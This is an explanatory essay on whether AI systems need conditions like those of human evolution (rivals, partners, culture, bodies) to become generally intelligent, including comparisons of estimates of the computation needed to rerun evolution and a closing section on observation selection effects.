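Doing algebra did not help any hominin leave more descendants. Humphrey remarked that although it might be odd for a biologist to explain why horses can't learn mathematics, it is not odd to ask why people can.

One answer is that mathematics is a by-product of general learning. Burkart and colleagues use algebra as an example of a skill that begins as slow, effortful reasoning and becomes automatic with practice. A skilled mathematician may solve an equation as easily as most people recognise a face, but that doesn't mean evolution supplied a special ability for equations. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, suggest something similar about clever ways of getting food. Only a few primate species have them, so they look more like a side effect of reaching a certain brain size than the reason brains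 grew. The by-product explanation is believable but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why only humans do algebra when many other animals also learn.

Another possibility is that people reuse abilities that evolved for dealing with one another. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge their arguments. This argumentative theory would explain why people readily find support for what they already believe and miss the flaws in it. That bias is a serious fault when someone reasons alone, but it does less harm in a discussion, where someone else is looking for the flaws. Persuaders and listeners could also drive each other's skill upward, in a version of the social arms race.

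Groups solve the four-card puzzle much more often than individuals. In an experiment David Moshman and Molly Geil published in 1998, about 9% of students solved it alone, compared with about 75% of groups of five or six. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group that size has only about a 40% chance of including one of them, so discussion must have helped people find an answer they would have missed on their own.

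A mathematical proof is an argument meant to convince any sceptic, so it makes sense that people would reuse this ability for mathematics. But the theory explains how people check proofs better than it explains how they think of them. Humphrey saw another problem in that social thinking often misleads people about things that aren't social. A gambler who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing is treating the wheel like a person who will eventually give in. Humphrey thought science had advanced largely because people trained themselves out of this habit.

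Accumulated culture explains why mathematics appeared so late and why people without schooling know so little of it, which neither of these accounts does. Few adults can multiply 47 by 36 in their heads, but written numbers let a ten-year-old do it with four easy multiplications and a sum (1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42 = 1,692). The Mundurukú of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers above about five. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues found that they could approximately compare and add large quantities about as well as French adults, but struggled with exact subtraction with numbers above four or five. The two groups presumably had much the same brains, so the difference probably came from what they had learned.

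But culture can't be the whole explanation. It took some general ability to invent each new piece of mathematics before anyone could copy it, and pupils need some to apply what they learn to problems their teachers never showed them.

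## The case that AI needs comparable conditions

Most researchers who make this case claim either that conditions like those of human ancestors would help an AI system become generally intelligent, or that few other conditions would work. Few claim that an AI system could never become generally intelligent without them. Some want AI systems to have rivals, while others want them to have partners, a culture to learn from, a body, or a great variety of tasks.

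### Why training tends to produce specialists

In a 2020 essay, Ngo considers the whole training environment, not only its social side. He asks how much better a generally intelligent network would do in a given environment than a narrow one, and how easily training would find the general one.

The possible settings of a neural network's weights form a landscape in which height represents error. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. The lowest point may correspond to a generally intelligent network, but training won't get there if all the nearby slopes lead to shallower valleys, where networks have only narrow skills. The hard paths hypothesis can therefore be true even if general intelligence would be the best strategy in most environments.

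Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI. Researchers built systems to play chess, then Go, then StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies. Each system was good at its game and little else. Ngo concludes that networks become good at exactly what they get feedback on. Large networks can even memorise random answers.

Training can only score a network on the tasks it includes, so it doesn't directly reward the ability to handle very different ones. Developers can add more tasks, but they can't cover everything they would want an AGI to do. They can also use regularisation, which refers to methods that discourage a network from memorising its examples. These methods may help a chess program handle positions it hasn't seen, but Ngo thought researchers knew little about whether they could produce the kind of generality that lets people do mathematics.

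The three games are good evidence that a machine can master one hard task without general intelligence. They are weaker evidence about training on a huge variety of material, and Ngo soon agreed that the language model GPT-3 was a reason to worry less about the training environment.

Ngo argues that humans becoming generally intelligent in an environment nobody designed for it may not support the easy paths hypothesis, because only beings whose environment produced general intelligence could raise the question. He also thinks the human environment may have been unusual. If humans became intelligent only because all ten traits and conditions on his list, from large groups to dexterous fingers, occurred together, engineers would find the combination hard to recreate. There may also be other conditions that nobody has identified.

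Ngo also imagines an animal species with as many neurons as humans have, in a brain that weighs no more than its present one and uses no energy. The species evolves for about a hundred million years without human contact, but only its brain can change. Almost any species would gain some new mental skills, because the brain's energy use would no longer hold it back. But Ngo expects that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to gain much from communicating. Language may not help even social species much, since none of them has developed even a rudimentary one. Other animals lack limbs suited to complex tools, or would soon exploit their prey so well that more intelligence would add little.

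Elephants are about the closest natural equivalent to this experiment. They are social and long-lived, they can handle objects with their trunks, and Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, three times the human number. But nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as the human cortex, so we can't learn much from elephants about what a cortex with as many neurons as ours would do in another body.

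The experiment therefore rests on Ngo's guess about how it would turn out. He adds that even the opposite result would be hard to interpret, because other animals share many conditions with humans. Sexual selection is ancient, for example. DNA can also hold only so much information, which might push brains towards general ways of learning rather than long lists of ready-made skills. If many species became intelligent because of such conditions, AI training might still fail to produce intelligence, because it wouldn't include those conditions by default.

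AI developers have advantages over evolution, such as being able to give a system human language instead of waiting for it to invent one. But other conditions looked harder to supply in 2020. Even the best video games didn't let players handle objects nearly as freely as they could with their real hands. Ngo also thought a system might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn to reason scientifically, and it isn't obvious where so many would come from.

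One objection is that researchers in 2020 still had plenty of environments that their systems couldn't master. Ngo answered by imagining that they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they wouldn't know what to train the system on, then the lack of a suitable environment would be holding them back.

If the hard paths hypothesis is true, training needs some special features. The candidates Ngo mentioned included other learning agents, realistic simulations and particular kinds of human feedback, and he didn't say that AI needs any one ancestral condition. He called the hypothesis plausible but was very uncertain about it.

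### A player with nobody to play against

Other learning agents are an attractive candidate because they can make an environment harder without extra work from its designers. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Go board. A lone player has to surround as much territory as possible with black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. The best solution is to fill the edge with 72 stones, which encloses the other 289 points. Once the player has found this solution, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way, and the result is Go, a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

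Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind thought that much of AI research faced the same limit as the lone player, because a system can become only as clever as its environments require. Building new environments by hand is as laborious as designing video games. They called this the "problem problem". They suggest that this problem did not arise in evolution because each species' innovations change the conditions for others. For example, early photosynthesising organisms released the oxygen that many later organisms came to depend on.

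An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that arises because several agents are adapting to one another. When one player changes strategy, the other's old habits stop working. The second player then has to choose a new strategy and learn the moves that carry it out, which gives the first player a new problem. Neither has to set aside time for exploring, because trying to win against a changing opponent pushes each of them into unfamiliar situations.

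The Go example shows that some solitary tasks run out of new problems, but not that they all do. A lone mathematician would never run out of theorems to prove. An evenly matched opponent adds a supply of problems at about the right level, since a beginner who plays another beginner wins often enough to learn something.

But rivals don't always keep producing new problems. In a population that mostly plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, paper has the advantage. As paper spreads, the advantage shifts to scissors and then back to rock. The players keep adapting but only relearn what earlier generations knew. The simulation by McNally, Brown and Jackson had a similar cycle, in which clever networks gave way to simple cooperators and then to defectors.

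Leibo and colleagues give several conditions for escaping such cycles. Agents must retain what they learned against earlier opponents, so developers usually train them against a large and varied set of older strategies as well as the newest one. The game must also allow a huge number of strategies, as Go and chess do. In a small game like rock-paper-scissors, even a player who forgets nothing will end up choosing each move a third of the time and have nothing left to learn.

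Cooperation can produce a sequence of challenges too. Suppose villagers share a pasture, and each gains by adding animals, even when the pasture can't support them all. One villager holding back wouldn't save the pasture, so the village needs a rule and a punishment for breaking it. But enforcing the rule takes effort, and everyone would rather someone else did it. If the village hires watchmen, it has to make sure they do their job. Each solution creates another problem, and Leibo and colleagues think these problems may keep growing in scope.

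They then ask whether all this would produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." Other animals also have rivals and partners, so these can't be what sets humans apart. Their explanation for the difference is that humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets innovations accumulate instead of going round in circles. They describe two feedback loops that could have built on it:

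- In the first, much as in the cultural brain model, useful techniques spread by copying and let the population grow. Growth then brings competition for resources, which prompts further inventions, and a larger population is less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies.
- In the second, a growing population gives bullies and freeloaders more opportunities. Groups punish aggressive men, sometimes by killing them, and over many generations people become tamer. Tamer people tolerate strangers better, which may have helped language to develop, and language makes it easier to spread reputations and organise punishment.

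In this account, the important features of the ancestral environment are rivals, partners and culture, and culture is the main reason humans differ from other apes. Leibo and colleagues say that AI research that copies only individual abilities, such as memory and planning, is probably incomplete, but they leave open how to create the two loops in a computer.

Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) make a stronger historical claim in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, a later overview of DeepMind's work. They write that living things acquired their ability to adapt and grow more complex "only through (social) interactions". But they count natural selection as one way this happens. In that broad sense, even a solitary octopus owes its intelligence to social interaction, because it evolved among predators and prey. The claim is then hard to deny,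 but it gives no reason to think that AI agents need companions. More specifically, they propose that agents that can learn from one another could pass on knowledge through culture, making later generations more intelligent.

### Where new knowledge comes from

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that because AI systems have already learned a great deal from text written by people, absorbing data is becoming less of an obstacle than generating new data. Its example is the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two narrow openings forms a pattern of bright and dark bands. The paper argues that a system trained on everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted the result.

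Reinforcement learning lets a system generate its own data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it soon settles into repeating whatever works. Other agents can disturb that routine. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want innovations to build on earlier innovations, and they describe three kinds of social structure that could help. Each of them also has a limit:

- Living side by side brings competition for resources and arms races. But in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the most skilled players converge on a few strategies that beat one another in a circle.
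- Lasting relationships allow cooperation, deception and learning from others. But when inventing something takes a lot of effort, copying it can pay better, and if everyone copies, nobody produces anything new.
- Groups sometimes become so integrated that they act as larger individuals, as cells did when they formed bodies. But the parts then tend to become simpler. Ants and other insects with highly integrated colonies, for example, have evolved specialised castes with smaller brains.

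Human culture partly avoids the third limit. Language lets groups coordinate and store knowledge outside any one brain, while people stay versatile and move between groups.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that researchers have had only partial success with each mechanism on its own, and that a system combining all of them is "more likely to succeed". They claim that rivals, partners and culture would help AI, but not that AI needs them. They also don't ask developers to replay human evolution. Some parts of the system could emerge through interaction, and engineers could build in others, such as curiosity or social learning.

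The double-slit example shows only that a learner sometimes needs new evidence, which is a narrower conclusion than theirs. A single system with a light source and two slits could collect that evidence itself. Other people may suggest which experiment to try or find mistakes in the result, but the bands would appear without them. The social argument better explains why a learner keeps trying new things than where its evidence comes from.

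### Was every leap in intelligence social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primates formed larger groups, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

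In their view, AI continues this sequence. Language models learn from the record of human communication and so already inherit the results of social life. If intelligence is inherently social, they argue, the way to more powerful AI is to build richer societies of people and AI agents instead of one enormous system. They consider partners, culture and institutions important, including institutions that make good use of conflict.

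In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika say that AI's lack of a body, a life story and lasting attachments is irrelevant to what it can do, and that AGI may already exist. On that view, AI may need what human societies produced, but developers don't have to recreate the conditions that produced it.

The argument uses "intelligence" to mean both a group's ability to solve problems and an individual's ability to solve unfamiliar ones. An institution can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, but that doesn't make the members any better at unfamiliar problems. The history of writing and bureaucracy therefore helps explain how people came to run empires, but explains less about how one person can learn algebra.

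The evidence on primates is much more divided than Evans and colleagues suggest. They say that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, "not habitat difficulty", and cite only a 1998 paper by Dunbar. Grabowski and colleagues list seven earlier studies that tested both ecological and social explanations for the size of the primate brain or neocortex. Four found only ecological factors, two found both kinds, and one, Dunbar's own study of 38 genera, found only a social factor. Grabowski and colleagues' own analysis also found both kinds, but primates in larger groups had slightly smaller brains.

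Even the main defence of the social brain hypothesis includes diet as a factor. Shultz and Dunbar found that body size, group size and fruit eating together best predicted the size of the whole brain. Their result for the neocortex supports the hypothesis more strongly, because the best predictors of its size were group size and the size of the rest of the brain.

These studies measured brains, but tests of behaviour give the claim less support. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes an experiment on self-control with 567 animals from 36 species. Species with more varied diets did better, especially among primates, regardless of group size. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a non-social one.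 Six species are too few to settle much, but if the pattern is general, larger groups alone would not explain general intelligence.

It may also be a mistake to treat group living and habitat as competing explanations. Bouret and colleagues note that more neighbours mean more competition for food, which may force animals to travel further or forage more skilfully. The evidence supports the view that social life was one of several pressures on primate brains, but Evans and colleagues can't use it to rule out habitat.

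The timing of the increase in human brain size is also a problem. Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that Agüera y Arcas thinks human brains began to grow when people banded together in societies. But forming groups can't have been enough, because other primates live in groups too, and Flinn and colleagues thought hominin groups were probably no larger than those of other apes.

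In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), Petter Holme objects to relying on analogies with human society. Groups can make people more foolish as well as more intelligent, and he sees no way to know yet which effect would be stronger among AI agents. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Evans and colleagues could reply that this is why agents need good institutions, but the result does show that adding partners doesn't automatically help.

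### The claim of strict necessity

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, goes further than any of these authors. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) proposes 23 candidate requirements for any general intelligence, human or artificial. They include a connection between symbols and the things they stand for, which Bakshi links to bodily experience, and the passing of knowledge between generations. Bakshi argues that progress on one requirement doesn't supply the others, so scaling up current systems can't produce AGI by itself. Of the ancestral features, the list includes bodies and culture, along with institutions and economic incentives.

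Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, and tries to deal with this by keeping only requirements that any general intelligence would have to meet. But we can't identify those requirements from one example. Bakshi argues, for instance, that an agent whose symbols have no connection to the shared world could not be a witness in court or make a contract. A court may have good reason to reject such an agent's testimony, but it doesn't follow that the agent couldn't learn chemistry.

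Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Because this definition is based on what a system can do, it makes the claim that general intelligence requires a body testable. A machine that met the definition without a body would disprove the claim, even if bodies mattered to human ancestors.

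## The case that engineers can do without the ancestral environment

Engineers may be able to reach general intelligence by a much shorter route than evolution did, because they can choose what to reward, whereas nobody designed the ancestral environment to make its inhabitants intelligent. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two versions of this idea. In the first, intelligence can't be an extremely hard problem if blind evolution solved it, so engineers should be able to find their own method. In the second, engineers run an evolutionary process on a fast enough computer. Both assume that human evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck.

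### Selection for other things

Natural selection favours greater intelligence only when it leads to more descendants. If a larger brain's demands outweigh its benefits, selection will remove an improvement that an engineer would keep. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit much from learning. Weak selection for intelligence also makes useful changes spread slowly, which delays any changes that build on them.

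Much of evolution had nothing to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, keep evolving in response to one another. Shulman and Bostrom think a large part of the selection in Earth's history may have gone into the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, whereas an engineer can plug a computer into a power supply. Selection also repeats its failures, because the harm done by a lethal mutation does nothing to prevent the same mutation, or similar ones, from arising again.

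A species can also get stuck. If every small change to a brain leaves the animal worse off, selection will preserve that brain, even if a bigger change would lead to a much better one. Gradient descent can get stuck too, as Ngo pointed out, but engineers can notice this and correct it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest adjusting how widely the process searches, or setting gradually harder tests so that there is always a small improvement to reward.

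*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) also points out that natural selection works with noisy results. A clever animal may drown in a flood that a duller one escapes by luck. If a mutation raises the chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 51%, it would take about 20,000 animals with the mutation and 20,000 without it to distinguish the effect from chance. An engineer could run the same number of trials as short test problems, which take much less computing than simulating whole lifetimes. Cotra also thinks natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depended on how many animals a habitat could support.

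Engineers could therefore probably do better than evolution, but nobody knows by how much. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### Abilities that need each other

Evolution also faced chicken-and-egg problems, as Byrnes pointed out in reply to Ngo's essay. Putting complicated ideas into sounds is useful only if listeners try to work out what the sounds mean, and listeners have no reason to try until somebody speaks that way. Similarly, people need certain mental abilities to build a technological society, but there may be little selection for those abilities until such a society exists. Byrnes suspects, without much confidence, that problems like these are why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve.

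Gavrilets and Vose's simulation had a delay of this kind, because the arms race couldn't start until two traits had arisen together. An engineer could have put both into the first generation.

Developers can give an AI system human language directly, a point Ngo added to his essay after Byrnes raised it. If group life mattered to human ancestors mainly because it got language started, developers don't need to recreate group life. But Ngo still thought that training on language alone might not produce the ability to reason.

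### Abstract worlds and realistic ones

Byrnes's argument concerns what an AI system can learn from, but a sceptic could still say that the system has to develop in a world much like the one where humans evolved. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, while engineers would have to compute every detail of a simulated one. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, the computing required would be far beyond what is feasible. Robots could use the real world instead, but only at normal speed, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important evolutionary developments this way might take millions of years.

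The best environment for evolving intelligence probably isn't a close copy of nature. Programs already work in abstract worlds, such as tournaments of simple games or systems of symbols in which they prove theorems. Engineers could design a world that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of fast reflexes or excellent eyesight. They also wouldn't need to simulate an organism's whole life to measure its competence.

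A simple world can still contain hard problems. For example, a computer can easily check a proof that was very hard to find. Cotra thinks some highly abstract mathematical environments could take little compute to run and still be rich enough for extremely intelligent agents.

It is hard to know what to test for. An environment that rewards proving theorems may produce a system that can only prove theorems, just as training on chess produced programs that could only play chess. Shulman and Bostrom don't describe an environment that would avoid this. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky accepts that giving an AI system enough practice at tasks such as scientific research may be prohibitively hard, even though he thinks Cotra's forecasts are more likely to be too cautious than too bold.

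But copying nature wouldn't solve this problem either. Every species has lived in a perfectly realistic world, and almost none has developed general intelligence. Realism therefore can't explain why humans did when other species didn't, though general intelligence might still require it.

### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. They counted neurons because testing an organism's intelligence would probably require simulating how its brain develops and learns. If the world's roughly 10^19 insects each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with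 fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

The simulation has to cover a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and Shulman and Bostrom wanted it to finish in one year. It would therefore have to run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is

operations per second = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per neuron per second

A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, to simulate one second of the neuron's activity. A model that reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as that. Models that represent whole groups of neurons at once need a hundredth or a thousandth as many operations as the simple model, which can be as few as about one per neuron per second.

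With these inputs, the required speed ranges from 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but the lower figure would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes, a thousandth of the rate in their least computationally demanding model.

The correction affects their conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would reach about 10^31 in a century, almost exactly the published lower figure. The conclusion is therefore clearly right if 10^34 is needed, but doubtful if 10^31 is.

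Cotra's estimate is a total number of operations, so it can't be compared directly with a speed. She was forecasting when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six estimates of the computing required was the total performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 operations per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, that makes 10^25 operations per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, the total is 10^41 operations.

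A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so Shulman and Bostrom's range of speeds, with the lower end corrected, gives totals of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51. The lower end is close to Cotra's figure, even though they counted mainly insects and she counted mainly worms. However, the two figures are close only if neurons are represented in the way that takes the least computation. With the simple model of individual neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's total would be 3 × 10^44, or 3,000 times Cotra's.

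### Adding the rest of the world

Both estimates count only neurons. Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that neurons respond to their environment, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the environment too. A program learning to play Go, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. His examples of environments to simulate range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, to a planet with an atmosphere as detailed as those in current weather models.

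Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* estimates the total computation for these examples. Over the history of animals, running Minecraft would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, and running a computer used to simulate the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29. Even the larger total is about four trillionths of Cotra's 10^41.

These figures suggest that simulating the environment would take very little computing compared with the neurons, but only because all the animals share one simulation. If each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needed as much computing for its surroundings as one copy of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10^48, or 50 million times the computing needed for the neurons.

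Sharing the simulated space sensibly would greatly reduce the computation needed. If engineers used as much computation for the environment as for the neurons, the total would only double. The environment's half would be enough to run four copies of Minecraft for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface. Whether that is enough depends on which details of the environment matter. Ahuja and Schmidt tried for about 15 hours to describe the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. They also realised that an estimate based on such a world would depend on their guesses about what evolution needed rather than on what had actually happened.

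The blogger Meandering Moose argues in *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* that it's a mistake to start with neurons. Neurons have a special role when one animal learns, because learning changes them. But evolution changes DNA, and whether an animal passes on its DNA depends as much on its heart, its gut and the weather as on its brain. On this view, the simulation should include every molecule.

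The post assumes one operation per atom per second, with 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^60 operations. (The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error.) One operation per atom per second is far too few, because atoms constantly affect one another. Molecular simulations usually advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, and one operation per atom at each step would bring the total to 10^75. But nobody has shown that simulating evolution requires this much detail. A wolf chasing a deer matters to the evolution of both, but simulating the chase doesn't require the position of every atom in their legs.

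The AI researcher Ege Erdil instead starts with the energy available. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, so the energy that reaches the Earth, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, limits how much computing evolution could have done. Ahuja and Schmidt explain that Erdil calculated the maximum number of erasures, then reduced it by about 11 orders of magnitude to account for the warmth of the Earth's surface, the inefficiency of living things, the many erasures in each operation and the energy that played no part in evolution. Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* puts the resulting total at 10^45 operations.

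Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on this by using the efficiency of the human body instead of the Landauer limit. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight does less computing than a joule of food in a person. The accompanying spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a person uses per brain operation. This gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

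The inputs in their report don't seem to lead to the published limit of 2 × 10^40 operations. Over a billion years, the Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules. A person uses about 100 joules a second, and Cotra puts the brain at about 10^15 operations per second, or 10^13 per joule. Multiplying the Earth's energy by that rate gives 4 × 10^46 operations, two million times the published limit. Even the lowest estimate of brain speed that Ahuja and Schmidt mention, 10^12 operations per second, gives 4 × 10^43. Unless the spreadsheet includes some large reduction that the report leaves out, the published figure is much too low to be an upper limit.

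A limit based on energy also applies only to the computing that living things did. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so we can't use the limit to work out how much a copy of the Earth would need.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Nervous systems, mostly of tiny worms | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected and converted to a total | Nervous systems, mostly of insects | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
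| Sempere's examples, converted by Ahuja and Schmidt | One shared environment, without the animals | 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 |
| *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, corrected | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |
| Erdil | Computing possible with the energy available to evolution | 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | The same, at the efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10^40 as published, about 4 × 10^46 from the stated inputs |

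### How far away that is

In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. By Cotra's figures, the animals of the past together performed that many operations every 50 seconds. Newer models may have used more, but even a run a hundred times larger would match less than an hour and a half of a history that lasted hundreds of millions of years.

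Whole data centres are also far too slow to perform Cotra's total number of operations. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the largest one to manage over 40 such runs a month by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so 40 runs a month is roughly 10^28 operations a year. At that speed, Cotra's total would take about ten trillion years.

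Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a single training run would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years. But the growth has come partly from developers spending more, and spending can't keep rising that fast for long. If only the computers improved, at the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, reaching 10^41 would take nearly a century.

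If better methods cut Cotra's total by 15 orders of magnitude, it would fall to 10^26, which is within reach of today's largest training runs. A reduction of that size is within the range Shulman and Bostrom thought possible, but Cotra allowed for only about five orders of magnitude by 2100.

A developer recreating only the ancestral environment could leave out the worms and start with early hominins. Simulating the brains of ten million hominins for 2.5 million years, at 10^15 operations per second each, would take about 8 × 10^35 operations. Simulating only 100,000 hominins would take 8 × 10^33, still 16 million times as many as were used to train Grok 4. These figures don't include simulating the landscape, and the developer would first need a working simulation of an australopith's brain.

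### Other routes

If copying evolution would take an enormous amount of computation, engineers have a good reason not to do it, but that counts against AGI only if there is no other way to build it. Chess programs beat the best human players without searching every possible game, of which there are about 10^120 by a well-known estimate, far more than any computer could search. Even *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, which gives by far the highest estimate of the computation needed to copy evolution, says that its estimate doesn't make transformative AI impossible.

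Children become generally intelligent with far less computing than evolution used. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years, and training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many. This comparison is very rough, because estimates of the brain's speed differ by more than nine orders of magnitude. Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that training resembles a lifetime of learning. If he is right, the amount of computing evolution used matters only if engineers have to repeat its search to find a learning system as good as the one children are born with.

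Engineers also have better ways to search than evolution does. In a network with a million weights, gradient descent finds the most useful direction in which to change all of them at once, using a few times as much computation as running the network. A random change of the same small size makes the network worse about half the time, and when it helps, the average improvement is less than a thousandth of what gradient descent achieves. Real populations do better than this because they try many mutations at once and sex combines the good ones. Still, Karnofsky considers an estimate based on evolution very conservative because engineers have this kind of advantage. Ahuja and Schmidt report that another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would reduce the weight of the evolution-based estimate in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3%.

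Cotra herself gave more weight to estimates based on training a network with roughly the brain's computing power. The medians of these estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending mainly on how long the system has to work before it gets useful feedback. A system learning to predict text can get feedback after every word, but some important abilities might need feedback over years, because natural selection may have shaped them over generations that long. In her model, slow feedback, rather than predators or rivals, is the feature of evolution that would take a lot of computation to copy.

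The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines one such system in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. It has a brain-sized network and learns to play many different games, which might teach it skills that work across all of them. It also trains on the whole internet by predicting the next word, and on pictures and videos by filling in missing parts. He gives it about 10^35 operations, a millionth of Cotra's total for evolution. Nobody has tried this on such a scale, so the proposal shows only that engineers could try things that take much less computation than repeating evolution.

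Engineers might still be searching the wrong designs. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an argument by Jennifer Lin that evolution searched a much larger variety of brain designs than AI researchers do, and that nobody knows how to specify that variety. Brains have complicated feedback connections, for example, and their structure changes during life. If general intelligence depends on a design that today's networks can't represent, more computing power won't produce it, however little of that power the training environment uses. But in that case researchers would need a better design, and simulating the ancestral environment and its social competition wouldn't supply one unless their search included such designs.

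## What our own existence can tell us

Undirected evolution produced general intelligence, which may suggest that suitable conditions aren't very rare. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued from human evolution that human-level AI is feasible.

Shulman and Bostrom use two scenarios to test the assumption behind this argument, that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. In one, a smooth series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence arises on most planets with life. In the other, intelligence takes so much luck that it arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both scenarios, every civilization that studies its own past will find that its planet's conditions were good enough for intelligence to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because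 only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

The effect doesn't apply to every ability. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. Bats are decent evidence that sonar isn't absurdly hard to evolve, because people could have lived on a planet without it. But nobody could have observed that their own planet lacked intelligent life. Ngo used the same reasoning to deny that human origins support the easy paths hypothesis.

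### Two ways to reason from being here

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your existence as favouring theories on which there are more observers.

Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and you start out thinking that two theories are equally likely. On the easy theory, intelligence arises on 900 of the planets. On the hard theory, it arises on one. Each planet with intelligence has the same number of observers. You then take into account that you are an intelligent observer.

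Under the self-sampling assumption, each theory keeps its probability of 50%, because whichever theory is true, every observer you might have been lives on a planet where intelligence arose. Under the self-indication assumption, you multiply each theory's probability by the number of observers it predicts. The easy theory predicts 900 times as many, so its probability rises to 900/901, or about 99.9%.

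The first answer depends on who counts as an observer. If apes counted and all 1,000 planets had apes, finding that you are a human rather than an ape would favour the easy theory under self-sampling too.

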